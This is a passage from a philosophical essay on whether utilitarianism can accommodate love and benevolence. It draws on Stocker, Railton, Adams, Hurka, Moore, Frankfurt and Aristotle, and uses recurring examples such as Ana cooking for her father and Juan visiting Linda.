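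The critic doesn't have to win this dispute, because it is about why love begins and lasts, while the argument from benevolence needs a premise about what loving people want for those they love. Hutcheson's parent loves a child who has done nothing to merit it, and still hates how the child behaves. The critic could therefore drop worthiness and say that benevolent people want others to be good as well as content. This still counts against hedonism, because on the drug Leo would enjoy life more but be a worse man. But the objection is less original, because people who have never thought about love can also complain that a world of contented scoundrels lacks something.

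### What utilitarians can reply

Mill would start by pointing out that good character is useful, since in real life idle and unkind people make life worse for everyone around them. A parent who has learned this may recoil from the drug even when the doctor promises that nobody will suffer, just as a miser keeps wanting coins he will never spend. This is a good explanation of why people would refuse, and the critic can't easily rule it out.

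Mill's other point, that virtue can become part of a person's happiness, helps less. It applies to people who want to be virtuous, and Leo won't want that once he has taken the drug. Even if his kindness is part of Carla's happiness, the only thing wrong with the drug would be that it upsets her, and the doctor could fix that by giving it to her too. If everybody took it and machines did the work, there might be more pleasure than ever but nobody worth knowing. A hedonist has to prefer that world to ours if the drug is strong enough.

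Utilitarians can also ask what happens to the unlovable. They count a disagreeable man's pain exactly as much as a charming man's. Edwards, by contrast, has his virtuous person wish extra good to the benevolent and forsake anyone who is irreclaimably an enemy of beings in general. Kant held that true human love is goodwill and makes no distinction between types of people, and Søren Kierkegaard thought that the task was to find the unlovable person lovable. (Soble's example of such a person is a scheming, physically offensive drug addict.)

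But someone can think it good for people to be lovable without giving lovable people's welfare extra weight. Let $L$ be the total amount of lovability and $c$ the importance of a unit of it, and rank outcomes by

$$W + c\,L.$$

Everyone's welfare still counts once in $W$. If a dentist can treat only one of two equally painful toothaches, it makes no difference which patient is kinder, because $L$ is the same either way. But if a surgeon can save only one of two patients, $L$ is higher if the kinder one survives, and many people would find that a repellent reason for choosing him. Hedonistic utilitarians have a similar problem. Other things being equal, they must save a cheerful patient before a gloomy one, because the cheerful one's remaining years would contain more pleasure.

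Finally, people who want others to be better can be tiresome. Velleman makes a related complaint about philosophers who define love as a set of desires to benefit, please and impress. He thinks a person who loved like that would be "an interfering, ingratiating nightmare". Wanting to improve people's characters could easily be worse, since they may not agree that they need improving.

Suppose the doctor has another drug, which would make Carla's surly neighbour kind without changing how much he enjoys his life. Carla would probably not slip it into his tea. She may think she has no right to, in which case his becoming kind would be good, but not good enough to justify drugging him. Or she may think that kindness does him credit only if he comes to it himself. A hedonist who wants to maximise pleasure would be similarly tempted to use the contentment drug on others, so people who care about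 character aren't the only ones who might interfere.

Milder pressure, such as praise and blame, works largely through the desire for other people's approval, which Smith thought could by itself lead only to "the affectation of virtue". If Carla nags Leo into thanking his grandmother for a jumper, he will say thank you, but Carla may not find out for years whether he was grateful.

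## Wanting to love as well as to be loved

Everyone could be worthy of love in a world where no one loved anyone. Most people would find such a world bleak. One explanation is the loving claim, that people want to love, and not only to be loved or to have the pleasures of love. Loving someone here means caring about that particular person for their own sake, as parents, friends and couples do.

People who love someone usually also get affection, company and enjoyment, so they can easily mistake a wish for one of these for a wish to love. Company is the easiest to separate from love, because someone can miss a companion's jokes without loving the companion. Thomas Hurka (2006), in *Value and Friendship*, points out that two people may like spending time together simply because they find each other funny, without caring about each other.

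### The actor and the father

Few people would want to change places with an actor whom everyone adores but who cares for no one. They may suspect that he is secretly lonely, so suppose that he enjoys his life as much as they enjoy theirs. Suppose too that he takes a pill each morning that gives him the warm feeling other people get from watching their children sleep, although his feeling isn't about anybody. Moore would say that the pill gives him very little of value. In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica*, he holds that the emotions we feel towards people have little value in themselves and become very valuable only when they accompany an awareness of qualities that merit them.

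Some of those who still wouldn't change places with the actor may just disapprove of him. The opposite case avoids this problem. A man's grown-up daughter has broken off contact with him for good. She is doing well and doesn't need him. He gets no affection or company from her, and loving her mostly makes him miserable. A doctor offers him a pill that would end his love and leave him cheerful. Many fathers would refuse it. They wouldn't be doing so for pleasure or for their daughters' sake, since the pill would make them happier and their daughters would never know.

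They may be clinging to what they are used to, as some people do when they refuse Nozick's experience machine. To test this, suppose another man learns that he has a daughter on the other side of the world, who is also doing well and whom he will never meet. The doctor offers him a pill that would make him love her as much as the first man loves his daughter, and be as miserable about it. Probably hardly anyone would take it. So the first father may have refused partly because he disliked change. Or perhaps people want to go on loving those with whom they have a history, rather than to love just anyone. The loving claim would then be true in a narrower form, much as the giving claim is most plausible about people who are already fond of somebody.

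### Aristotle's mothers

In *Of loving and being loved* (*Nicomachean Ethics*, Book VIII, chapter 8), Aristotle says that most people would rather be loved than love, because being loved is rather like being honoured. This makes them fond of flatterers, who pretend to love more than they are loved. But he argues that friendship lies more in loving than in being loved. His evidence is that some mothers give their children to others to rear, yet still know and love them. They are content to see their children do well, even though the children don't know who their mothers are and so give them none of what a mother is due. Aristotle adds that we praise people for loving their friends.

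The loving claim need only be that people want both to love and to be loved. If Aristotle is right about most people, it can't be that they want to love more than they want to be loved. The mothers want both too, since he says they do without love in return only "if it be impossible to have both". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Love* notes that they are also a special case, because Aristotle allows that a parent's love can be one-sided, though he generally makes reciprocity a condition of love and friendship.

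The mothers' behaviour also doesn't establish the loving claim. They love their children and delight in loving them, but a woman who is content to see her son thrive may want only that he thrive. To find out whether she also wants to love him, we would have to promise her that he will thrive anyway and then offer her the doctor's pill. Aristotle doesn't consider such a test, but it is hard to imagine many of his mothers taking the pill.

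### Needing something to love

Frankfurt tries to explain why anyone should want to love. In *The Reasons of Love*, he describes love as caring, with no ulterior purpose, that someone or something should exist and do well. He argues that love gives us final ends, things we pursue for their own sake. Someone who loved nothing could still be very good at getting what he wanted, but he would have little reason to want one thing more than another. The adored actor, for example, can get a table at any restaurant in the city but has nobody he particularly wants to take there.

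If this is right, loving matters to the person who loves, even if he gets nothing back. But this view may seem to turn the beloved into a means. If a man loves his daughter because he needs a purpose in life, she seems to be serving his need. Frankfurt replies that the lover gets this benefit only if he cares about the other person selflessly, so his interests and his selflessness don't conflict. Sidgwick had said something similar about the pleasures of kindness. A retired man may buy a dog because he wants something to look after, and six months later be walking it in the rain for the dog's sake.

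Like the wish to give, the wish to love must not be someone's main motive when they help a friend. As Hurka observes, a true friend who sees you in pain mainly wants to relieve it. The claim that people want to love as well as to be loved is therefore more plausible as a claim about what they want when they consider their lives as a whole.

Frankfurt's argument also supports less than the loving claim requires, because on his account people can love things other than people. A mathematician devoted to number theory has a final end, so if she would still feel that something was missing, the reason can't be that she has nothing to live for. She also can't fix this just by deciding to love someone. According to *What can we learn about romantic love from Harry Frankfurt's account*, Frankfurt thinks that love can never be a matter of choice. This makes wanting to love different from wanting to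 give. Ana can cook for Ben this afternoon, but the actor may want to love somebody and find that he can't.

### Support given and received

If caring for others gives people a purpose, it might also be good for their health. The best-known evidence is *Providing social support may be more beneficial than receiving it* (2003), in which Stephanie Brown and her colleagues studied 423 older married couples in Michigan. They compared the support people said they gave and received with who died over the next five years. Those who gave practical help to friends, relatives and neighbours were less likely to have died, as were those who gave emotional support to their husbands or wives. Once the researchers took giving into account, receiving support made no difference. The University of Michigan's *People who give, live longer* reports that people who gave no help to others were more than twice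 as likely to die as people who gave some, though about three quarters of the participants had given some unpaid help in the previous year.

The obvious difficulty is that sick people can do less for others and are also more likely to die. A woman with a failing heart, for example, may stop driving her neighbour to the shops. Brown and her colleagues adjusted for physical and mental health, personality and other differences, but an interview can miss an illness that has already made someone do less for others. Illness also increases the support people receive. *Social support receipt as a predictor of mortality* found slightly higher death rates among people in rural South Africa who received more support, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Any real difference would presumably reflect illness rather than harm from the help.

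Later studies have found smaller or less clear effects. A study of 2,669 people aged 67 or over in Taiwan, *Association of providing/receiving support on the mortality of older adults*, found that those who lived with their families and gave support had an 11 per cent lower mortality rate, after adjustment for health. *The protective effect of social support on all-cause and cardio-cerebrovascular mortality* followed middle-aged and older adults in the United States for about eight years. Those with high scores for social support died at a little over half the rate of those with low scores. If the scores mostly reflect what people can get from others, it is unlikely that only giving matters. Mugisha et al. (2018), in *Social Engagement and survival in people aged 50 years*, describe earlier findings on giving and receiving as mixed, with some studies finding almost equal benefits to well-being.

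Experiments can deal with the problem of health by assigning people at random to help others or not. *Voluntary work for the physical and mental health of older volunteers*, a review of research on volunteers aged 65 and over, could use 26 studies in its synthesis, but only three of the included studies were randomised trials. It found that volunteers were less likely to die, though the effects were small. The researchers planning a new trial say in *Study protocol of the 'HEAL-HOA' dual randomized controlled trial* that research is far from establishing that volunteering improves health. On a much smaller scale, *We Feel Good* describes an experiment in which people wrote either a supportive note to a friend or a description of their route to school or work, and then went through something stressful. Writing the note reduced their systolic blood pressure, but not their cortisol or the stress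 they reported. (Thinking about a friend may be more soothing than thinking about a bus route, whether or not one is being supportive.)

Even a large and well-established effect would be only indirect evidence for the loving claim. Someone can run errands for a neighbour she dislikes, and a bedridden man can love his grandchildren without being able to do anything for them. People who want to love also don't usually want it as a way to live longer. If loving does lengthen people's lives, a utilitarian will count the extra years as welfare.

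### Love as something to maximise

A consequentialist can also accept that love is good in itself and try to bring about as much of it as possible. Moore did so, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) points out that Hastings Rashdall, Franz Brentano and J. M. E. McTaggart held similar views. Philosophers call this position ideal utilitarianism. Its supporters deny that pleasure is the only good, but still hold that we should produce as much good as possible.

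In *The Ideal*, Moore says that personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty are by far the most valuable things we know of, and that the purpose of all our duties, public and private, is to bring about as much of them as possible. One of his examples shows that he doesn't mean pleasant feelings of affection. He imagines a universe containing just one person, who forever enjoys beautiful scenery and the company of admirable people, although none of it is real. Moore judges this universe much worse than one in which the scenery and the people exist. This is partly because the second universe contains more admirable people, but he also thinks the deluded person's life is worse simply because his beliefs are false. The example predates Nozick's experience machine by seventy years, and has the advantage that it doesn't depend on whether anyone would choose to enter a machine. Moore also requires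 the beloved to be good, which anyone who thinks that love doesn't depend on merit will dispute.

McTaggart ranked love even higher, holding that it has a "unique and supreme" goodness (Bieber, 2014, *Love and Ethics in the Works of J. M. E. McTaggart*). Bieber argues that consequentialists who value love highly must take friendships, romances and family bonds as seriously as health or freedom from suffering when they choose between policies, and should give people more opportunities to form such bonds if this doesn't sacrifice too much of other goods. A council that moved a street of elderly neighbours into better flats in six different suburbs would have to count the friendships it broke up. Even so, McTaggart recommended pleasure as a guide to deciding what to do, though he thought it fallible. He and a hedonist could therefore disagree about what is good and still give the council the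 same advice.

Hurka makes the most precise proposal, building on Moore's idea that loving something good for its own sake is itself good. Loving here includes wanting the thing, working for it and taking pleasure in it. Hurka adds that the love is always worth less than its object. The simplest rule is that love of a given intensity is worth a constant fraction of its object's value, such as a quarter.

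Suppose that Ben's enjoyment of his birthday dinner is worth 8, and that Ana wants him to enjoy it. On Hurka's rule, her wanting this is worth 2, so the two together are worth

$$8 + \tfrac{1}{4}\times 8 = 10.$$

If Ana were indifferent to whether Ben enjoyed it, the total would be only 8, even if they both felt just as much pleasure. A hedonist can't draw this distinction. Hurka also thinks active efforts to bring about a good may be especially valuable, so he could count the evening when Ana cooks as better than the one when the caterer does.

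The rule also explains why nobody should make others needy in order to care for them. If Ben has a toothache worth −8 and Ana's compassion is worth 2, the total is −6, which is worse than no toothache and no compassion. The rule therefore counts against the way Mrs Fidget treated her family. At the end of Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*, Sydney Carton goes to the guillotine in place of the man Lucie loves. He gives up any chance of loving her in future to make her happy, and Hurka's rule implies that her happiness is worth more than his love for it.

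### One old friend or two new ones

If love is a good to be maximised, it seems Ana ought to drop her friend Carla when doing so would let her make two new friends. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), thinks this gets friendship wrong. In a passage that Hurka quotes, he says we would not think it showed how much someone valued friendship "if he betrayed a friend in order to make several new ones". On Scanlon's view, people who value friendship are above all loyal to the friends they have, and any desire for there to be more friendships comes second.

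Hurka replies that a maximiser can say nearly all of this. He thinks Ana and Carla's history together gives Carla's happiness extra value from Ana's point of view, and so gives their friendship extra value too. (Moore couldn't say this, because he denied that anything could be good only from one person's point of view.) If the history makes the friendship count three times as much as a new one, two new friends are not enough to replace Carla. Betraying Carla would also make her unhappy. If it reduced her happiness by 8 units, then on the one-quarter figure Ana would have to care about 32 units of happiness in her new friends' lives to make up for it, even ignoring the history. A consequentialist about value can also add that lying to people is wrong, whatever good it does, and worse if they are friends.

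But enough new friends would still outweigh Carla. Hurka accepts that the priority of existing friendships isn't absolute, and notes that people sometimes reasonably leave an unsatisfactory relationship in the hope of a better one. That seems right about a friendship that has gone stale, but it is harder to accept if Ana and Carla get on as well as ever and Ana would be leaving only because the new friends outnumber Carla.

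The appeal to history does deal with another difficulty. Suppose that Carla emigrates and her equally lovable twin sister moves into her house. If Ana took a pill that made her love the sister just as much, the amount of affection in the world might be unchanged. Ana would have no false beliefs, so Moore could not object on that ground. But Ana would have lost her friend, and Hurka can explain why the sister is no replacement, because she and Ana share no history.

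Shared history is less help to someone deciding about other people's friendships. Suppose two girls at a primary school are inseparable, and the head teacher is thinking of putting them in different classes. She expects their friendship to fade and each girl to make a new friend, so there will be two friendships instead of one. The girls' parents might accept this if she thought it would be good for the girls. They would be much angrier if she did it because the girls' friendship was discouraging four lonely children from making friends, and those four would pair up once the girls were separated. Yet this also replaces one friendship with two, and the head has no shared history with any of the children that would make one friendship count for more.

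Some philosophers would say that the head should respect the girls' friendship, which means not destroying it even to create more friendships elsewhere. Hurka thinks they may well be right, but that we can't learn this from the nature of friendship. Friendship consists of attitudes to other things that matter, such as a friend's happiness, and what those attitudes should be depends on whether we should respect goods in general as well as promote them. The parents' anger fits his view fairly well, because they would also object if the head gave their daughter's lunch to two hungrier children, which has nothing to do with friendship.

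## The reply that utilitarianism sets a standard and does not prescribe motives

The head teacher had to decide about other people's friendships. Some critics doubt that a utilitarian can have friends of her own if she does everything to maximise total welfare.

Stocker (1976) argues in *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories* that people who take their motives from these theories will miss much of what is valuable in life. If they find their motives elsewhere, those motives will not match what they think valuable, a split he calls "schizophrenia".

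His main example is a hospital visit. You are recovering from a long illness, bored and restless, when Smith comes to see you again. You thank him for crossing town to cheer you up, and he protests that he always tries to do his duty. At first you take this for modesty, but as you talk, it becomes clear that he means it. He has come out of duty rather than friendship, or perhaps because he knows nobody who needs cheering up more and would be easier to cheer up.

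Stocker aims this example at people who act from duty in general, and Smith may be a Christian or a communist. But the last of Smith's possible reasons is the one a conscientious utilitarian would give, and you would probably prefer that he hadn't told you.

### Why the motive seems to exclude love

Stocker begins with an egoist who cares only about his own pleasure. Love is one of the greatest sources of pleasure, so the egoist has reason to want it. But loving someone partly means acting for that person's sake, and the egoist acts only for his own. He can share dinners, films and sex with someone, but he will not love that person, because anyone who gave him the same pleasures would suit him just as well.

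A utilitarian isn't selfish, but Stocker thinks she has the same difficulty. If Ana looks after her father, Ben, for the sake of total pleasure, he matters to her as a place where pleasure can be produced. Counting love itself as a good, as Moore did, doesn't help. If Ana keeps up the relationship for the sake of the good, she might as well take up skiing if it produces as much good. If she keeps it up for the sake of love in particular, anybody who inspired as much love could replace Ben. She could say that she wants the love between herself and Ben specifically, but Stocker doubts that she would then still be trying to maximise anything.

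This is convincing about a person who has only one ultimate aim, but it is less clear that the aim harms someone who also has others. Ana could care about both the total and Ben for his own sake, as a doctor can want both to earn a living and to cure her patients.

### A test of acts and a way of deciding

Utilitarians reply that Stocker has mistaken a test for a method. The test is whether an act produces the most welfare, and an act can pass it whatever the person was thinking about at the time. Whether people produce more welfare by thinking about total welfare is a question of fact, and among friends and relatives they usually don't. So a utilitarian has a utilitarian reason to think about her father instead of total welfare. Similarly, someone might judge a night's sleep by whether it lasted eight hours, but she will probably sleep less if she lies in bed trying to reach eight.

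Mill replied to his critics by distinguishing the standard of right action from the motives for acting. He thought that ninety-nine hundredths of our actions come from motives other than duty, and rightly so. A man who saves someone from drowning does right even if he hopes to be paid for it. This shows that bad motives don't make an act wrong, but not which motives people should have.

Sidgwick went further, in a passage that Adams (1976) quotes in *Motive Utilitarianism*, and said that universal benevolence is not always the best motive. He argues that if experience shows that people in general will be happier when they often act from other motives, utilitarians should prefer those motives. This extends his paradox of hedonism from one's own happiness to everyone's.

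The philosopher R. M. Hare built a theory on this distinction in *Moral Thinking* (1981). At what he calls the intuitive level, people follow settled principles and attachments without working out the consequences. At the critical level, they use utilitarian reasoning to choose which principles and attachments to cultivate, and to decide what to do when these conflict. An archangel who knew everything and had no biases could do all his thinking at the critical level. Human beings lack the time and information for this, and they easily persuade themselves that whatever suits them is best for everybody, so they do better to think mostly at the intuitive level.

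Hare applies this to parents. He thinks that if mothers cared equally for all the world's children, each child would probably be worse looked after than now, because the responsibility would be spread too thin. Ana might reason in the same way about daughters and fathers on a quiet evening in January, but on Ben's birthday in June she would think only about the fennel.

### Juan, Linda and the well

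Railton (1984) describes two devoted husbands in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*. When a friend admires how well John treats his wife, John says that people should help each other when they are specially well placed to do so, and that he knows her needs better than anyone else does. He is affectionate and sincere, but his wife might be hurt to hear it. Juan, the other husband, says, "I love Linda. I even like her." He doesn't appeal to the general good until his friend asks about the needier people he could be helping. He then says that the world is better for having marriages like his, and that nobody could have one if everyone kept asking who was most in need.

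Subjective consequentialism, as Railton uses the term, is the view that we should decide by trying to work out which act would do the most good. Objective consequentialism is only the view that the right act is the one that would in fact do the most good. Railton calls Juan a sophisticated consequentialist because he is committed to living in the way that does the most good but not to any particular way of deciding. Juan usually does things for Linda's sake, but he would try to change his way of life if he didn't think it was morally defensible. Railton calls this a counterfactual condition on Juan's motives.

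Railton uses the example of a tennis player to show how somebody could acquire such motives on purpose. The player is so obsessed with winning that he plays badly, and a professional advises him to become absorbed in the game itself. He does, and he wins more and comes to enjoy tennis for its own sake. He would have given up the experiment if his play had got worse, and he has never had to hide from himself that he wants to win.

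Railton then gives a harder case. Juan and Linda work in different places and normally meet every other week. One week she seems depressed and harried, so he decides to make an extra trip. With the money for the fare, OXFAM could dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Suppose Juan knows that the well would do more good, even after allowing for Linda's low spirits, his own guilt and any harm to the marriage. He still goes to see Linda.

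Railton says that Juan has acted wrongly. But Juan would have had to be less devoted to Linda to stay at home and write the cheque, and he might then have done less good over his whole life, perhaps because he would have grown cynical and self-centred. The best character for him to have may therefore be one that sometimes leads him to knowingly do less good than he could.

This goes well beyond advising people not to calculate, since Juan already knows which choice would do more good. Railton says only that devoted husbands may do more good than detached ones, and the argument depends heavily on whether they actually do. That is an empirical question, and he offers no evidence beyond some plausible remarks about burnout. Some people could presumably skip many visits, pay for many wells instead, and stay quite fond of their wives.

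### The visitor to Chartres

Adams's *Motive Utilitarianism* appeared directly after Stocker's paper in the same issue of the *Journal of Philosophy*. Adams considers the view that one pattern of motives is morally better than another to the extent that it is more useful to have. He uses an example to show that the most useful motives need not be those that lead to the most useful acts.

Jack loves art and is visiting the cathedral at Chartres for the first time. He had planned to stay for the morning, but he is so excited that he stays all day. He will miss dinner, drive for hours in the dark, which he hates, and have trouble finding somewhere to sleep. The day is well worth it on the whole, but he is now looking at some sculptures on the choir screen that he doesn't much enjoy and won't remember well. He would be happier on balance if he skipped them and left earlier, and he more or less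 knows this. He goes on looking because he wants to see everything in the cathedral more than he wants to maximise happiness.

With some invented figures for Jack's pleasure over the whole trip, the possibilities are these:

| What Jack cares about most | What he does | Pleasure from the cathedral | Cost of leaving late | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing everything | Stays too long | 20 | 4 | 16 |
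| Seeing everything | Leaves on time | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Maximising happiness | Leaves on time | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Jack could leave on time if he wanted to, and he would then get 20 instead of 16, so by the utilitarian test his staying is wrong. But someone as keen as Jack won't want to leave. The Jack who would leave promptly is the one in the last row, whose concern for the total has spoiled his pleasure in the rest of the building. The keen Jack therefore has the better motives, although they lead him to act wrongly. His pleasure in the cathedral can't justify the time he spends at the choir screen, because it comes from his enthusiasm and not from that time.

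A utilitarian might argue that Jack did nothing wrong. Suppose he used to be painfully conscientious and took a course of what Adams calls "capriciousness training" to cure himself. The course and the wasted hour might then be parts of a single right action, just as we don't say that a man rightly jumped from a burning building and then wrongly hit the ground. Adams rejects the comparison because the man has no further choice after he jumps, whereas Jack can still walk away from the choir screen.

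Motive utilitarianism is also more than advice to cultivate useful motives. Adams imagines Martha, an overscrupulous utilitarian who has repeatedly tried and failed to develop warmer interests, and Mary, who has had them all her life without trying. Martha has done everything she could, but a motive utilitarian still has a reason to say that Mary has lived better.

Adams thinks that someone who held both theories would want the kind of conscience that made them worry a lot about doing serious harm and hardly at all about small losses. They would conclude that "There is a time to be moral, and a time to be amoral." But then it is hard to see why causing small losses would be wrong in any serious sense. Adams prefers a view he calls conscience utilitarianism, which holds that people have a duty to do only what the most useful kind of conscience would require of them, so Jack does nothing wrong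 by looking at the choir screen.

This is a good answer to Stocker in Ana's case. If daughters who want to cook for their fathers make for a happier world than daughters who count up pleasures, a motive utilitarian will be glad that Ana wants to cook for hers. He can be glad even on the occasional birthday when she would have done more good by volunteering at a shelter.

### Hiding the theory

If people do more good when they don't think about total welfare, they might do even more if they had never heard of utilitarianism. Sidgwick accepted this, and thought it might in some circumstances be best if only an enlightened few believed in utilitarianism and they kept quiet about it. Williams called this "Government House" utilitarianism, after the residences of British colonial governors, who thought they knew what was good for the people they ruled.

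Hare's theory puts the governor and the governed inside one person, and Williams objected to that as well. In her quiet hour in January, Ana regards her love for Ben as a device that tends to produce happiness. When she is with him, she regards it as a response to him. Williams doubted that she could keep seeing it in the second way while sincerely believing that the first was the whole truth. Stocker similarly thinks that someone who comes to believe that love needs an outside justification can keep loving only through something like self-deception. He wonders whether an egoist who had trained himself to care about others would need a mental alarm clock to remind him to check occasionally whether caring was benefiting him.

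Railton replies that people often avoid unhelpful thoughts without deceiving themselves. A timid employee may know that he will never ask for a rise if he stops to deliberate about it, and a tightrope walker knows not to reflect on the value of concentration. Neither has to forget anything to do this. Juan can also answer both of his friend's questions, one after the other.

This seems right when people merely don't think about the theory, but not believing it is a different matter. Railton imagines an all-knowing demon who will punish humanity horribly unless people adopt a Kantian morality. Utilitarians would then have reason to become Kantians, and perhaps even to erase utilitarianism from human memory. He denies that this would make the theory false, because whether a theory is true is a separate question from whether people should accept it. Anyone who insists that a true morality must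 always be fit to announce is refusing to judge announcements by their consequences.

He is surely right about the logic, because a claim can be true even if it is bad for people to know it. The practical worry is more serious. Stocker describes a patient in a psychiatric hospital who asks when he can go home, and a psychiatrist who answers, "Very soon." The patient then learns that this psychiatrist tells people whatever he thinks it would be good for them to hear. From then on they can hardly have a conversation. If utilitarians had a reputation for hiding their real views whenever it was useful, nobody would learn much by asking them about ethics. Utilitarians would have to count that as a harm, and usually a large one.

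Utilitarians don't need secrecy to answer Stocker's original charge, though. They only need to show that someone can hold their theory and also love, as Juan seems to.

### Whether love survives the condition

Linda may not be satisfied. Juan loves her, but he would try to live differently if he became convinced the greater good required it. She may wonder whether a love with that condition is what she thought it was.

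Railton answers that a commitment can be genuine without being unconditional. A man can't put both his spouse and his child above everything else, since they might need him at the same moment, but he can care about each of them for their own sake. People's affections also change when a friend grows dull or moves far away, but that doesn't mean the two were never friends.

Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, argue that this reply misidentifies the problem. They hold that relationships differ in the conditions that govern them as well as in people's motives. For example, a man might play squash with his boss every Thursday, enjoy her company, and never think about his career while they play. But if she left the firm, he would stop seeing her immediately. Most people would hesitate to call him her friend, even if she never left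 and he never found out what he would have done.

Much depends on the condition under which Juan would leave Linda. She could hardly complain that he would leave if she started poisoning people, but she could complain if he would leave as soon as he met a lonelier woman to whom he could do slightly more good. In the second case Juan would be like the man with the squash racket, and his good intentions wouldn't make that much better.

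But Railton's Juan isn't like that. He made the extra trip to see Linda even though he knew that the money would do more good elsewhere. The condition applies to his way of life as a whole. If the most useful character he could have is one that would never abandon her, then he should have that character, even though it would lead him to act wrongly in some unlikely emergency. He can love Linda while believing that it could be wrong to stand by her. Many parents think that they would save their own child before five strangers, and some of them also think that this would be wrong, but nobody concludes that they don't love their children.

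So someone who believes in the utilitarian standard can still love another person, provided that they wouldn't always live up to the standard. It is more doubtful that someone who always lived up to it could, and Cocking and Oakley may well be right on this narrower point.

### Caring about strangers as one cares about friends

Some utilitarians have recently given Stocker a bolder answer. They think he and others imagine that impartial people care about their friends as little as the rest of us care about strangers. An impartial person could instead care about strangers as much as the rest of us care about our friends.

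The argument starts from what happens when people get to know each other. If Carla gets talking to the man who has cleaned her office for years, she may discover that he is funny, is teaching himself the accordion and worries about his brother. She comes to care how things go for him. Her reasons for wishing him well lie in what he is like, and he was like that before they ever spoke. It seems, then, that she had been missing reasons to care about him, and presumably she is missing similar reasons to care about everyone else in the building. On this view, people who love someone correctly recognise why that person matters, but they love only a few people, and adding up everyone's welfare is only a way of keeping in mind all the people they will never get to know.

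This is a good reply to the complaint that utilitarians treat people as containers for pleasure, since someone who cared about each person for that person's sake could still add up their welfare. It also suggests a kinder reading of Smith, who might have crossed town because he cares about every patient in the hospital the way most people care about their friends.

You might still have preferred him to come because it was you. George Orwell objected in his essay on Gandhi that love means nothing to ordinary people unless it means loving some people more than others. Getting to know people doesn't always lead to love either, and sometimes it leads to dislike. Ana's feeling for Ben also goes beyond appreciating what he is like. If she came to know a stranger just as well and found him just as delightful, she would wish him a happy birthday, but she would still want to cook for her father. *The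 special obligations objection* (Chappell and Meissner, 2023) examines how far impartial utilitarians can accommodate the parallel claim about duty, that parents owe more to the children in their care than to strangers.

### Love that does no good

Railton and Adams together answer most of Stocker's charge. Utilitarians can love their friends for their friends' sake, and they usually have good utilitarian reasons to do so. But these reasons all depend on love being useful, and sometimes it isn't.

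Recall the father who could take a pill to stop loving his estranged daughter. His love does her no good and mostly makes him miserable. If a motive utilitarian counts only pleasure and judges the father's motives by their effects in his own case, he has to say that the father would have better motives after taking the doctor's pill. He might judge motives by their average effects instead, since fathers who love their children are generally a good thing. Adams mentions a reason to prefer averages, which is that an industrialist's greed may happen to do more good than kindness would, and we still think it the worse motive. But averages depend on how one describes the motive. Love for one's children is very useful on average, whereas hopeless love for a child who wants nothing to do with one probably isn't. (Adams himself isn't inclined to believe that any purely utilitarian theory of motives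 is correct.)

In any case, the doctor is offering one pill to one man, not asking about fathers on average. A hedonistic utilitarian who thinks the pill will make the man happier and hurt nobody has to approve of his taking it. Many people would think that he had lost something worth having. They may be wrong, but they disagree with the utilitarian about what is good, and the distinction between standards and motives can't settle that disagreement.

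The same is true of Ana's two evenings. A hedonist can now welcome her wish to cook for Ben as the kind that usually makes people happier, and hope that she never wonders about it, but he still has to rank the two evenings equally.

Railton thinks utilitarians were wrong to reduce everything valuable to happiness, and he cites Nozick's experience machine as evidence. Besides happiness, his list of goods includes knowledge, purposeful activity, autonomy, solidarity, respect and beauty, and each has some weight in the total that Juan is supposed to promote.

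## The reply that the wish to give can be counted as welfare

Railton can give weight to Ana's cooking by adding goods to his list. Someone who wants to keep welfare as the only good can reply without adding any goods. If Ana wants to cook for her father, cooking benefits her, either because she enjoys having done it or because she gets what she wanted. On this reply, that benefit is counted in the total with everyone else's, so the critic has found nothing that the total leaves out.

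### The sum for one dinner

Suppose the dinner is worth 10 units of welfare to Ben. The effort of cooking it lowers Ana's welfare by 3 units, and the glow she gets from cooking it raises her welfare by 2. The caterer's dinner is free, and we can ignore the caterer's own welfare.

| What happens | Ben's dinner | Ben's pleasure that Ana cooked | Ana's effort | Ana's glow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
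| The caterer cooks | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Ana cooks, and Ben doesn't mind who did | 10 | 0 | −3 | 2 | 9 |
| Ana cooks, and Ben is glad that she did | 10 | 2 | −3 | 2 | 11 |
| The caterer cooks, but Ana and Ben both believe that Ana did | 10 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 14 |

The first three totals are sensible enough. A home-made dinner is worth the trouble if it matters to Ben that Ana made it, and otherwise she might as well leave it to the caterer. If she had a broken wrist and cooking lowered her welfare by 8, the total would be only 6 even with Ben's pleasure that she had cooked, so she should use the caterer.

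The last total is a problem for a hedonist. Somebody has given Ana a false memory of cooking, and the hedonist has to call this the best of the four evenings, even if she wanted to cook for Ben and not just to enjoy thinking she had. The second row is awkward too. Ana may still want to cook when Ben doesn't mind, even though she knows the effort will outweigh the glow, and the hedonist has to call this a small mistake.

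A desire theorist avoids both results by counting whether Ana gets what she wants. Measure the strength of her desires by what she would choose, and let her wish to avoid the effort have a strength of 3. If she would rather cook, her wish to cook must be stronger than that, say 4. The total is then

$$10 - 3 + 4 = 11,$$

which beats the caterer's 10 even if Ben doesn't mind who cooks. Any strength above 3 gives the same verdict, so whenever Ana would rather cook and it makes no difference to anybody else, her cooking increases the total. A false memory won't do instead, because what she wanted was to cook.

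This is the best version of the reply. In ordinary cases it ranks the evenings as the critic does, but for a different reason. For the desire theorist, Ana's cooking is good because she wants to do it, and counting the kitchen tiles would be just as good for her if she wanted that as much. The disagreement matters once somebody can change what she wants. If a pill replaced Ana's wish to cook with an equally strong wish that a caterer do it, she would save herself the effort, and the total would be 14. A desire theorist who counts the new wish has to recommend the pill, whereas the critic thinks Ana would have lost something worth having.

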